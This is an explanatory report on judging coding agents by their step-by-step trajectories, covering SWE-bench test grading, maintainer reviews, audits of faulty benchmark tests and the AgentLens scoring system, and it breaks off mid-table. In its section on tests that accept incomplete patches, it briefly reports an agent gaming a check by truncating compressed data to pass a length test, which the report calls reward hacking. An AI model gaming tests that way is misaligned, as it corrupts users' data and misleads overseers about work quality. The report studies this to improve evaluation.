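# Judging coding agents by their steps: what trajectories can tell us for deployment, training and code approval

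## What is a coding agent's trajectory, and which decisions might it inform?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase by calling tools in a loop. Someone gives it a bug report and access to a project's files. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and uses the result to choose the next one. The loop runs until the agent produces a candidate fix, as described in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The fix is a patch, a file that lists which lines of code to remove and which to add.

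A language model on its own only produces text. The software that turns the text into real commands, sends back the results and keeps the loop going is the scaffold, which some developers call a harness. OpenHands, for instance, is a scaffold that gives a model a shell, a file editor and a browser. When people quote a score for "an agent", the score belongs to the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has a striking case: the model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, then 95% after engineers repaired faults in the grading and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold. (They changed both at once, so the scaffold's share of the gain is unknown.)

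The trajectory is the ordered record of one attempt. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, write it as a sequence of triples:

$$\mathcal{T} = \big((t_i, a_i, r_i)\big)_{i=1}^{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, and $t_i$ is the thought at step $i$, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. The action $a_i$ is the tool call, and $r_i$ is the result the tool returns, which other researchers call the observation. In one step, the thought might be that a comparison operator looks wrong, the action an edit to that line, and the result a message that the file has changed. The 120 trajectories that Bouzenia and Pradel studied, from three agents, averaged about 24 steps.

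### Grading by tests

Most evaluations of coding agents ignore the trajectory and look only at the patch. The standard method comes from *SWE-bench*, in which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They looked for accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and also altered the project's test files. They then split each change into the tests and the fix, and ran the tests with and without the fix.

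Running the tests with and without the fix identifies two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail without the fix and pass with it, check whether the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both times, check that nothing else has broken. Jimenez and colleagues excluded any task without at least one fail-to-pass test. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the new tests. Once it hands in a patch, the grading program takes a clean copy of the project, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs everything. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. A test that does not run counts as a failure, and there is no partial credit. (The tests can themselves be wrong or incomplete, which is a large subject of its own.)

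In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out some files, and the model wrote a patch from them without being able to run anything, so it was not working as an agent. By the start of 2026, according to Anthropic, the leading models had passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked by hand. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes later benchmarks that add other programming languages, issues that include images, and longer tasks. The harder SWE-bench Pro still relies on the same two kinds of test.

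### Two runs on one bug

An invented example shows what this grading leaves out. Suppose a Python library has a function that calculates how many pages a list of search results needs. With 101 results and 20 to a page, it returns 5 instead of 6, so the last result never appears. The function divides and rounds down when it should round up.

Two agents attempt the fix. Each can run a small set of checks, made up of the project's existing tests and the example from the bug report. The command prints only how many checks failed, so an agent has to open the details to get more information.

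| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **E**: searches the project for the page-count function | **E**: opens the file with the page-count function |
| 2 | **E**: reads the function, where the division rounds down | **I**: adds 1 to the result |
| 3 | **I**: makes the division round up | **V**: runs the checks; one fails |
| 4 | **V**: runs the checks; all pass | **E**: opens the failure: 100 results now give 6 pages, not 5 |
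| 5 | | **I**: removes the added 1 and rounds to the nearest whole number |
| 6 | | **V**: runs the checks; one fails |
| 7 | | **I**: without opening the failure, changes the same line to round up |
| 8 | | **V**: runs the checks; all pass |

The letters come from *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), a system for scoring trajectories. E stands for exploration (reading and searching), I for implementation (editing the source) and V for verification (running tests, or re-reading a file after editing it). The example omits a fourth label, for bookkeeping. Run A is E, E, I, V, the sequence Sahoo and colleagues use to illustrate a clean run. Run B is E, I, V, E, I, V, I, V.

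Both runs end with the same one-line patch, and SWE-bench would mark both "resolved". The weak spot in run B is step 7, where the agent tries another way of rounding without looking at why the last one failed. Sahoo and colleagues call this a blind retry, though here it happened to work. Going round the loop more than once is not in itself a fault. At step 4, the agent opens the failure, learns that exact multiples of 20 must keep their old answer, and tries something else, which is ordinary debugging.

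Real pairs of runs are less clear-cut. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows two runs of the scaffold SWE-agent, with different models, on the same issue in the web framework Django. The patches were almost the same. With the model Devstral-Small, the agent took 15 steps: it wrote a test that reproduced the bug, edited the file piece by piece, repeated a failed edit twice, and ran its test before submitting. With DeepSeek-V3, it took nine steps and made a single edit, but submitted without running any test. Neither agent ran the project's existing tests to see whether it had broken something. The shorter run looks more like run A but has no V, so choosing the run with fewer steps would have meant choosing the one that checked less.

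### Outcome and process

Outcome evaluation judges an attempt only by its result, while process evaluation judges it by the steps that led there. Earlier research compared the two on mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that on grade-school problems both kinds of feedback gave similar rates of wrong final answers, but models trained directly on final answers more often reached a right answer through a wrong step. The best of these models did so 12.4% of the time, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that, on harder problems, a grading model trained on step-by-step labels was clearly better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

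The analogy with code is limited. A human labeller can usually tell whether a line of algebra is right or wrong, but opening a file is only useful or wasteful, depending on what information the agent already had and what it did next. Judging a coding agent's process therefore requires some idea of what a sensible approach looks like, and there may be several.

Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. Its engineers found such checks too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers had not thought of, and they say it is often better to grade the result than the path. They also say they regularly read trajectories, because when an attempt fails, the record shows whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a good solution. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly argues that most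 teams grade an agent like a student sitting an exam, so when the pass rate drops they can't tell whether, say, the agent forgot to run the tests before submitting. Reading trajectories is compatible with not grading them, because the steps can show what happened even when they are a poor basis for a grade.

### What the agent did and what it wrote

A trajectory contains two kinds of evidence. The actions and observations are a log of what happened, for example that the scaffold ran the tests at step 6 and one check failed. The thoughts are the model's own account of why it acted, which can leave out what caused the action.

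The evidence for this comes mostly from outside coding. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models that relied on hints planted in a question mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, looked for the gap in agents playing poker. Each agent had to write down its estimate of its chances, the odds on offer, the rule it was following and its decision. Claude Haiku 4.5's actions differed from its stated decisions in only 0.7% of cases, but it misapplied its own rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions. In one hand, it put its chances at 42% against a threshold of about 22%, restated a rule under which it should raise, and then called.

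Wang's study also shows that scoring thoughts automatically can mislead. When a simple program guessed the agent's decision from its free-form reasoning, the apparent mismatch rose from 0.7% to 26.4%. Most of that mismatch arose because the program picked up options that the agent had mentioned and rejected.

The thoughts still carry some information. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers gave small agents built on Qwen models written reasoning that contradicted their history about whether a file was locked, and the next command tended to follow the reasoning. In software repair, Bouzenia and Pradel found that actions that do not match the preceding thought are rare but strongly associated with failure or higher cost. Their study had only 40 runs per agent, about 10 of them successful, so it is hard to say how much information the thoughts carry.

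Suppose the thought at step 7 of run B had been "The failure shows that rounding to nearest loses the last page." It would read like a diagnosis even though the agent never opened the failure. The model may still have worked the problem out from the code alone, without writing down its reasoning, and we can't rule this out from the log. But the log shows that the agent gathered no new information between the failed check and the next edit. Liu and colleagues go further and leave thoughts out of their analysis altogether, because they found them too hard to tell apart.

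### Training, deploying, merging

The quality of an agent's work informs at least three decisions, although people often discuss it as if there were only one. Each decision is about a different object, and the agent's steps matter to a different degree in each.

Trajectories might inform the choice of which runs to train on, because in supervised fine-tuning a model learns to imitate example trajectories step by step. Sahoo and colleagues note that collections of training runs such as SWE-Gym and SWE-smith commonly select on whether the patch passed. That rule would include both run A and run B, and run B, which is twice as long, would supply more steps to imitate, including step 7. If imitating such steps does harm, the harm appears later, in every run of the trained model, where it is hard to trace back to its source. Throwing out a good run wastes the computing time that went into it and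 perhaps loses an unusual route that the model would have benefited from seeing. A mistake about one run among thousands hardly matters, but a flawed selection rule repeats the same mistake many times. Only an experiment can show whether selecting on the steps produces a better agent.

A deployment decision depends on how the agent, meaning the model and scaffold together, will behave on tasks it hasn't yet been given. Results vary between attempts, so a single trajectory is weak evidence, and a team needs to see patterns across many. Sahoo and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds by repeated trial and error may become unpredictable when repositories are large, tests are expensive or actions are irreversible. This claim is not a measured result, but it is plausible. Step 7 of run B took only a few seconds. If each check took an hour, the same habit would waste hours, and if the agent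 were guessing at commands that alter a live database, it could destroy data. A bad agent's faults affect every task it is given until someone withdraws it, but a team that rejects a good agent loses the work it would have done.

Merging means accepting one patch into the codebase. Runs A and B produced identical patches, so it would make no sense to merge one and refuse the other. The trajectory may help a reviewer decide where to look harder (at a patch that no one has tested, for example), but users only run the code. A wrong merge can expose them to a bug or a security hole, and although the team can revert the change, it can't always undo the damage. A wrong refusal usually means some extra reviewing time and another attempt. Sahoo and colleagues state that a trajectory with a high score may still contain an incorrect or insecure patch, and that their score is not a mechanism for approving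 code automatically. The decision to merge has to rest on evidence from the patch itself, which in most evaluations means test results.

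## How much does a passing test say about the code?

A test suite can pass a patch that is incorrect or incomplete, or fail one that does everything the task required. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error a false positive and the second a false negative.

With the page-count bug, a wrong patch could pass or a correct one could fail. Run B's faulty first edit, which added 1 to the result, would pass if the hidden tests checked only the case of 101 results. If the original developer had fixed the bug with a new helper function called `ceil_div` and the tests imported it, Run A's correct patch would fail because the agent couldn't have known the name.

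False positives raise a benchmark score and false negatives lower it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A patch can also work correctly and still be code that the project wouldn't want.

### What maintainers think of patches that pass

One way to check a test result is to have a project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, review the code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in a March 2026 study with four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

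For the main analysis, METR sent maintainers only patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, roughly as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches included 47 written by humans that the projects had merged. Reviewers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Some of that is taste, and METR treats 68% as the ceiling for these reviewers and divides every acceptance rate by it. Take an invented agent that passes the tests on 60% of tasks and gets its patch accepted on 24%. The raw gap is 36 points. After the adjustment, the acceptance rate becomes

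$$\frac{24\%}{68\%} \approx 35\%$$

and the gap shrinks to 25 points. (The test score needs no adjustment, because all of the human patches pass the tests.) The study's real averages were close to this: a gap of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

The adjustment is based on only 47 reviews, and METR's error bars don't include its uncertainty. With so few reviews, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. For the invented agent, that would put the gap between 16 and 30 points, so there is still a gap, but its size is uncertain.

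Maintainers rejected some passing patches because they did not resolve the issue, had bugs or broke other code, all of which better tests could have caught. They rejected others for poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, though such code may work perfectly well. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for failing at the core job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 did substantially worse than the Anthropic models.

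METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. Better prompting might also fix many of the problems with quality that reviewers raised. The reviewers worked without continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The agents' patches all came from a single scaffold.

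The study's largest limitation now is its age, since it includes no model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR found hints that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year. But the difference was small and statistically insignificant among models that were the best available at their release. We can't tell from this study whether the gap is wider or narrower for current agents.

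### Tests that reject good patches

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on a small, non-random sample of 27 tasks with failing patches, and the maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one. OpenAI looked at the tasks where models kept failing and found that the tests there rejected valid patches much more often.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks this way.

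In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task, from the code checker pylint, is to produce diagrams that show type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a valid solution that doesn't use that name makes them crash before they check anything. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task, from the mathematics library SymPy, is based on a change that fixed three bugs in one function. The description covers only one of them, and models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

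GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, even though faults like these should lower every model's score. On one of them, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", which it had learned in training. When tests are too strict, a pass may show that the model remembers the original fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

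That recommendation lasted less than five months. The leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on 8 July 2026, reports what the company found when it audited that benchmark too.

The audit began with an automated filter that checked each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts and traces of their failures, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task inside the project's code, where they could run the tests and look for common ways that attempts failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before using the automated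 analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered tasks that the filter had missed.

OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the implementation that the prompt does not specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
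- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.

Only low test coverage lets bad patches pass, while the other faults make good patches fail. OpenAI estimated that these faults together affect about 30% of tasks, and it retracted its recommendation.

If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. Even if it solved all of the 72.6% that are sound, at least 7.7 points of its score came from broken tasks. Some of those passes may have been easy because the tests checked so little. Others would mean that the agent guessed or remembered something that the prompt didn't contain. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-Bench Pro, such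 a score would show how much of the rise took place on sound tasks.

Starting from failures is a natural way to find tests that are too strict, but it works less well for tests that are too lax, because an incomplete patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate. This may partly explain why the engineers picked low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

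### Tests that accept incomplete patches

Finding false positives requires rechecking the patches that passed. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to do this for 4,487 passing runs from 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. For each run, an agent broke the task description into separate requirements, looked for any that the patch might violate, and wrote a test for each suspected violation. A test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and the patch failed it. A second agent then checked that the task description required the tested behaviour.

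By this standard, 34.4% of the passing runs were wrong. The rate varied a great deal between benchmarks, as the three largest show:

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Share refuted | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |

DeepSWE's developers wrote its tests from scratch, specifically to avoid the weak tests that other benchmarks inherit from old code changes. One of its tasks asks for a way to assign values to part of an array, such as every second element in reverse. The tests always copied the values from a separate array. An agent's patch passed them but went wrong when someone assigned an array to a reversed slice of itself, because it overwrote elements that it still had to read. Some passes were less innocent. On another task, the tests only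 checked that a compressed snapshot was shorter than a baseline, and the agent's code cut the data off one byte below the limit, which corrupted it. (This is reward hacking, a subject for a later section.)

Every refutation comes with a test that anyone can rerun, which makes it better evidence than an AI judge's opinion alone. But deciding what a task requires still takes judgement, and no maintainer made those decisions. Yao and colleagues also tried to save work by applying tests written for one run to all the other runs on the same task. This refuted many more patches, but the full audit confirmed only 49% of those refutations, mainly because the task descriptions were ambiguous. The 34.4% figure could change a fair amount if someone else decided what the descriptions imply.

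*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier attempt on SWE-bench Verified, reports a higher figure. It used language models to write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then to write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 19.78% of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

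Part of the difference between 7.6% and 19.78% may come from the agents, since Yao and colleagues tested only GPT-5.6 on this benchmark. They also argue that Yu and colleagues derived their tests from the reference patch, so a patch can fail over choices that the description leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message. Yu and colleagues did include a step to remove such tests, but their main example shows that they can be hard to identify. Twenty-five patches for a Django task passed the database password to another program without first converting it to text. The original tests used only a text password, so the patches passed, but a password stored as a number would cause an error. That is a real bug, though reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether it means the agent failed the task.

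Both estimates are well below the share of passing patches that METR's maintainers rejected on the same benchmark. The models differ, and the maintainers applied a stricter standard, also rejecting code that worked.

### Maintainers' standards and newer models

Lu and colleagues tried to build the maintainers' standard into the grading. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has an interest in how people measure such agents. More than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects and wrote the grading criteria, including which faults would block a merge. One task was to write a single function that prints all warnings in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so a test of behaviour would still pass. But if someone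 later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place, and under the criteria this is a reason to refuse the patch.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) tests later models on a harder version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are weighted, and any patch that fails a blocking criterion gets zero, so 45.5% is not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Maintainers set the criteria in advance but did not review the patches, so the scores can't be used to update METR's 24-point figure. They do suggest that late-2026 models still often fall short of what maintainers want on large tasks.

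Maintainers make mistakes too, so their approval of a change is good evidence that the project wants it but weaker evidence that it works. When Cognition checked reference solutions taken from the original projects, it often found subtle cases that they handled badly, and in 80% of the tasks its final reference solution differs from the change the project merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, found that the tests accompanying most merged fixes also pass on the unfixed code, so those tests cannot show that the fix made anything faster.

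These findings count against relying on outcome scores alone, but it doesn't follow that process scores would fix their problems. METR's maintainers judged patches without seeing the trajectories, so their reviews don't show whether the rejected patches came from worse runs. OpenAI did use records of failed attempts, but to find faults in the tasks rather than to grade the agents' work. Some quality problems might show up in the steps, since an agent that never opens the neighbouring files has little chance to learn the project's conventions. But another agent could read all of those files, run every test and still write clumsy code. To find out how often each happens, someone would have to score the runs behind METR's patches and check whether the scores predict which patches the maintainers accepted.

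## How can a passing run be graded on the way it reached the patch?

AgentLens, a system from Microsoft that Sahoo and colleagues released in May 2026, computes a score from a run's steps. It takes the log of a run, compares it with other runs that passed the same task, and returns a number from 0 to 100. No language model takes part in the scoring, so the same log and the same comparison runs always give the same number. (Podivilov and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated system, which relies partly on reviews written by language models, as *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) points out.)

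Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run with a low score a lucky pass. The term refers only to the score, so judging whether the agent was really lucky requires knowing how AgentLens computes that score.

### Labelling the steps

AgentLens first labels every action E, I, V or, for bookkeeping and thinking steps, O (orchestration). Labelling by tool alone would put 70–80% of the steps in a single category, and the same action can serve different purposes. An agent that opens `test_api.py` before changing anything is probably learning how the project works, but one that opens it after an edit is more likely to be checking its work. The labeller therefore tracks whether the agent has edited any source code, and which files, and applies seven rules in a fixed order. Four depend on the type of tool, so searches get E and source edits get I. The other three depend on what has happened so far.

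To test the labels, Sahoo and colleagues had five software engineers and two language models label 200 actions. At least two-thirds of the annotators agreed on 192 of them, and AgentLens matched their answer 93.8% of the time. Most of the errors were cases where an agent read a file after an edit, which the annotators labeled as a check and AgentLens labeled as exploration.

In some of these cases, the label depends on which command the agent used. When an agent re-reads a file it has edited, the step counts as verification if it uses the scaffold's own reading tool, but as exploration if it uses `cat`, a terminal command that prints a file. Under the scoring formula described below, one label earns credit for progress and the other loses points, even though the agent did the same thing.

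### A graph of routes that worked

AgentLens also needs a standard to compare the run with, and a single good run would be a poor one because a bug can usually be fixed in several ways. It therefore merges several passing runs of the same task, five in the main experiments, into a graph called a prefix tree acceptor, a structure from automata theory. Runs that begin the same way share a path until they first differ, so every path from the start to an end point is a sequence of steps that worked at least once.

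With the page-count bug, suppose that the references are run A and an invented run C. Both search for the function and read it. Run A then makes the division round up and runs the checks. Run C first writes a test that reproduces the missing last page, and only then edits and checks. The graph has a shared stem of two steps, followed by a fork:

- search → read → edit → run checks
- search → read → write a test → edit → run checks

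A new run can match either branch.

Real runs rarely contain identical actions, so AgentLens has rules for when two actions count as the same. They match if their content is identical, if they concern the same function or class, or if they read or edit line ranges that overlap by at least 30%. Terminal commands match if they do the same kind of job and share enough words, so a search with `grep` can match one with `rg`.

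For edits, these rules mostly compare where the agent changed the code, not what it wrote. Run B's faulty first edit, which added 1 to the result, would match run A's correct one because both change the same function. A run can therefore follow the reference closely and still end in a wrong patch, which is one good reason the score's creators warn against using it to approve code.

*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) had already used merged runs for a stricter check. Its method looks for the steps that every successful route passes through. In the paper's example, an agent opens VS Code and searches some files. A loading screen appears in only some runs, so it is optional, but every run reaches the main window, so that step is essential. A new run passes if it contains all the essential steps in order, even if it also contains other steps. With three reference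 runs, the method correctly sorted 25 others into passes and failures, but this was a small synthetic test that used screenshots of an interface instead of code.

AgentLens measures how much a run resembles the graph without separating essential steps from optional ones, so leaving out an optional step can also lower the score.

A graph built only from successes also has a limit that better merging can't remove. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) cites Gold's 1967 result that valid examples alone can't identify the process that generated them. The graph records routes that some agents took, so if a new run leaves it, the graph alone can't show whether the agent went wrong or found a good route that none of the references used.

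### Four signals and two formulas

AgentLens computes four signals for each run:

- Structural alignment, $\Phi_{\text{struct}}$, compares the run with the best-fitting path through the graph. It combines the share of the path's steps that the run contains in the right order with the share of the run's own steps that match the path in any order.
- Set coverage, $\Phi_{\text{cov}}$, is the share of the graph's steps, across all branches, that the run matches in any order.
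- Trajectory coherence, $\Phi_{\text{coh}}$, measures how steadily the run moves from reading to editing to checking.
- Temporal profile similarity, $\Phi_{\text{temp}}$, measures whether the run does each kind of work at about the same time as the references.

For the last of these, AgentLens cuts the run into three equal parts and calculates the mix of E, I, V and O in each. It then compares each mix with the one in the same part of the reference graph:

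$$\Phi_{\text{temp}} = 1 - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \text{JSD}\big(P_{\text{run}}^{(k)} \,\|\, P_{\text{graph}}^{(k)}\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. Run B edits at its second and seventh steps, so it would lose points here if the reference runs read first, edited in the middle and tested at the end.

The combined score is a weighted sum:

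$$f = 0.20\,\Phi_{\text{struct}} + 0.15\,\Phi_{\text{cov}} + 0.30\,(100\,\Phi_{\text{coh}}) + 0.35\,(100\,\Phi_{\text{temp}})$$

The first two signals are percentages. The other two run from 0 to 1, so the formula multiplies them by 100. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights on a separate pilot set of 278 runs, trying combinations in steps of 0.05 and keeping the one that best distinguished passing runs from failing runs. Choosing the weights this way strongly affects what a low score can mean.

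Coherence is the easiest signal to work out by hand. AgentLens looks at each change from one step to the next. A move forward, such as E→I, is a pivot, and a move back, such as V→E, is a backtrack. A move to O is a confirmation. Two steps in a row with the same label count as neither progress nor regress. With $p$ pivots, $c$ confirmations, $b$ backtracks, $r$ blind retries and $T$ transitions in all,

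$$\Phi_{\text{coh}} = \frac{p + c}{p + c + b} \times \left(1 - \frac{r}{T}\right)$$

(The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Run A is E, E, I, V. It has two pivots, no backtracks and no blind retries, so its coherence is $\frac{2}{2} \times 1 = 1.0$.

Run B is E, I, V, E, I, V, I, V, which gives seven transitions and one blind retry. Its score depends on how the formula treats V→I, the move at step 7 from a failed check straight to another edit. Sahoo and colleagues name V→E and I→E as backtracks but not V→I, and the numbers in their own worked example only add up if V→I counts as progress. Run B then has six pivots and one backtrack:

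$$\frac{6}{7} \times \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.73$$

If V→I also counted as a backtrack, the result would be $\frac{5}{7} \times \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.61$. Run B's combined score would then be about 12 points out of 100 lower than run A's, instead of about 8.

On the first reading, run B's only backtrack is step 4, where the agent opens the failure to see what went wrong. That was its most sensible step. If it had skipped step 4 and guessed again, it would have had no backtracks but two blind retries in six transitions, and its coherence would have fallen to 0.67. The penalty for blind retries keeps the more careful run ahead, but only by about 2 points in the combined score.

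A second formula decides which tier a run falls into. It includes a term for the outcome, worth 10 points to a run that passed, and it has its own cutoffs:

| Tier score | Run passed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | Ideal | Partial-fail |
| 47 to below 70 | Solid | Partial-fail |
| Below 47 | Lucky | Off-track |

Every passing run gets the same 10 points, which don't affect how passing runs rank against each other. With those points, a passing run needs only 37 more from the rest of the formula to avoid the lucky tier, while a failing run needs 47 to count as a partial failure.

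### What AgentLens found

Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all using the OpenHands scaffold. A reference graph needs at least two passing runs, and 47 of the tasks had enough. The main results cover 1,815 runs on those 47 tasks, of which 1,136 passed and 679 failed. When AgentLens scored a passing run, it left that run out of the reference graph.

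The full collection has 1,389 passing runs, so the selection left out 253 of them. Dropping the thirteen tasks with at most one pass each explains no more than 13 of those. Something else must have removed the other 240 or more, perhaps a limit on graph size, which did exclude some cases in the pilot.

Among the 1,136 passes, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky. A program then sorted the lucky passes into five kinds:

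| Kind of lucky pass | Runs | Average steps | Runs with no verification step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 19 |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | 35.6 | 17 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 12.1 | 18 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 1 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 15.5 | 2 |

In minimal runs, the agent takes at most eight steps, wastes none of them and checks nothing. Brute-force runs contain blind retries, loops or similar thrashing. In incomplete implementations, the agent seems to have made only part of the fix. Excessive exploration means a long, unfocused search. The program applies these criteria in order and classifies any remaining run as an unusual but valid approach.

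Some of the examples support the idea that a pass can hide a badly conducted run. GPT-4.1, given a one-line bug to fix in Django, made the right edit at step 6, and the relevant tests passed at step 43. It then continued for another 57 steps, repeatedly listing the same directories, and used 2.6 million tokens in all. None of this appears in the test results, though whoever pays for the agent would want to know about it. Across the lucky passes, the average brute-force run used about 25 times as many tokens as the average minimal one.

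Other examples fit their labels less well. On a task in the plotting library Matplotlib, GPT-5.2-Codex spent its first four steps searching the wrong directory. It then found the right file, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, fixed the code with a single edit, and ran the script and some edge cases. AgentLens classified this run as brute-force convergence because 12 of its 18 steps looked wasteful and its coherence was only 0.20, but it sounds more like a slow start.

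Sahoo and colleagues attribute the passes by incomplete implementations to gaps in the tests, which is plausible, since other audits have found many incomplete patches that pass. But AgentLens infers that a fix is incomplete from its small overlap with the reference runs, 16.7% on average, and an agent that found a shorter, complete fix could also have a small overlap. AgentLens doesn't confirm the inference with a new test that the patch fails, whereas Yao and colleagues did this for each patch they refuted.

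One task from the web library Requests produced 16 of the 122 lucky passes, more than any other task. Sahoo and colleagues describe five passing runs on it, with scores from 22 to 88. In the best run, GPT-4o found the faulty line, fixed it, added a regression test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes. In two of the worst, the agent apparently never edited the source code. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug and stopped there, and GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching.

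Those two runs should not have passed, because every SWE-bench task has a fail-to-pass test and an agent shouldn't be able to resolve the task without changing the source. AgentLens may have missed edits that the agents made through terminal commands, which would make the runs' scores wrong, or the tests for this task may be unreliable, which would make the passes wrong. Either way, it would be worth checking the other lucky passes on this task before using them to draw conclusions about how agents work.

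The faults that AgentLens detects also correspond poorly to the tiers. Regression loops, in which the agent falls back to an earlier phase of the work, appear in 47.6% of Ideal runs but only 18.0% of Lucky ones. Blind retries appear in 44.5% of Ideal runs and 39.3% of Lucky ones, but a group of them wastes an average of 11.4 steps in a Lucky run and 2.7 in an Ideal run. A blind retry is therefore weak evidence of a run's tier, although a long series of them might be stronger evidence.

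Missing verification is another example. The system flags it in 94.3% of lucky passes, but the table shows that only 57 of the 122 had no verification step at all. Most of the others must have checked something, but not everything the reference runs checked.

### Ranking the models

The share of passes that were lucky varied widely between models, and ranking the models by the average score of their passing runs changed the position of every one:

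| Model | Lucky passes | Pass rate | Average score of passes | Rank by pass rate | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 87.9% | 66.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.8% | 67.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 77.3% | 56.7 | 3 | 6 |
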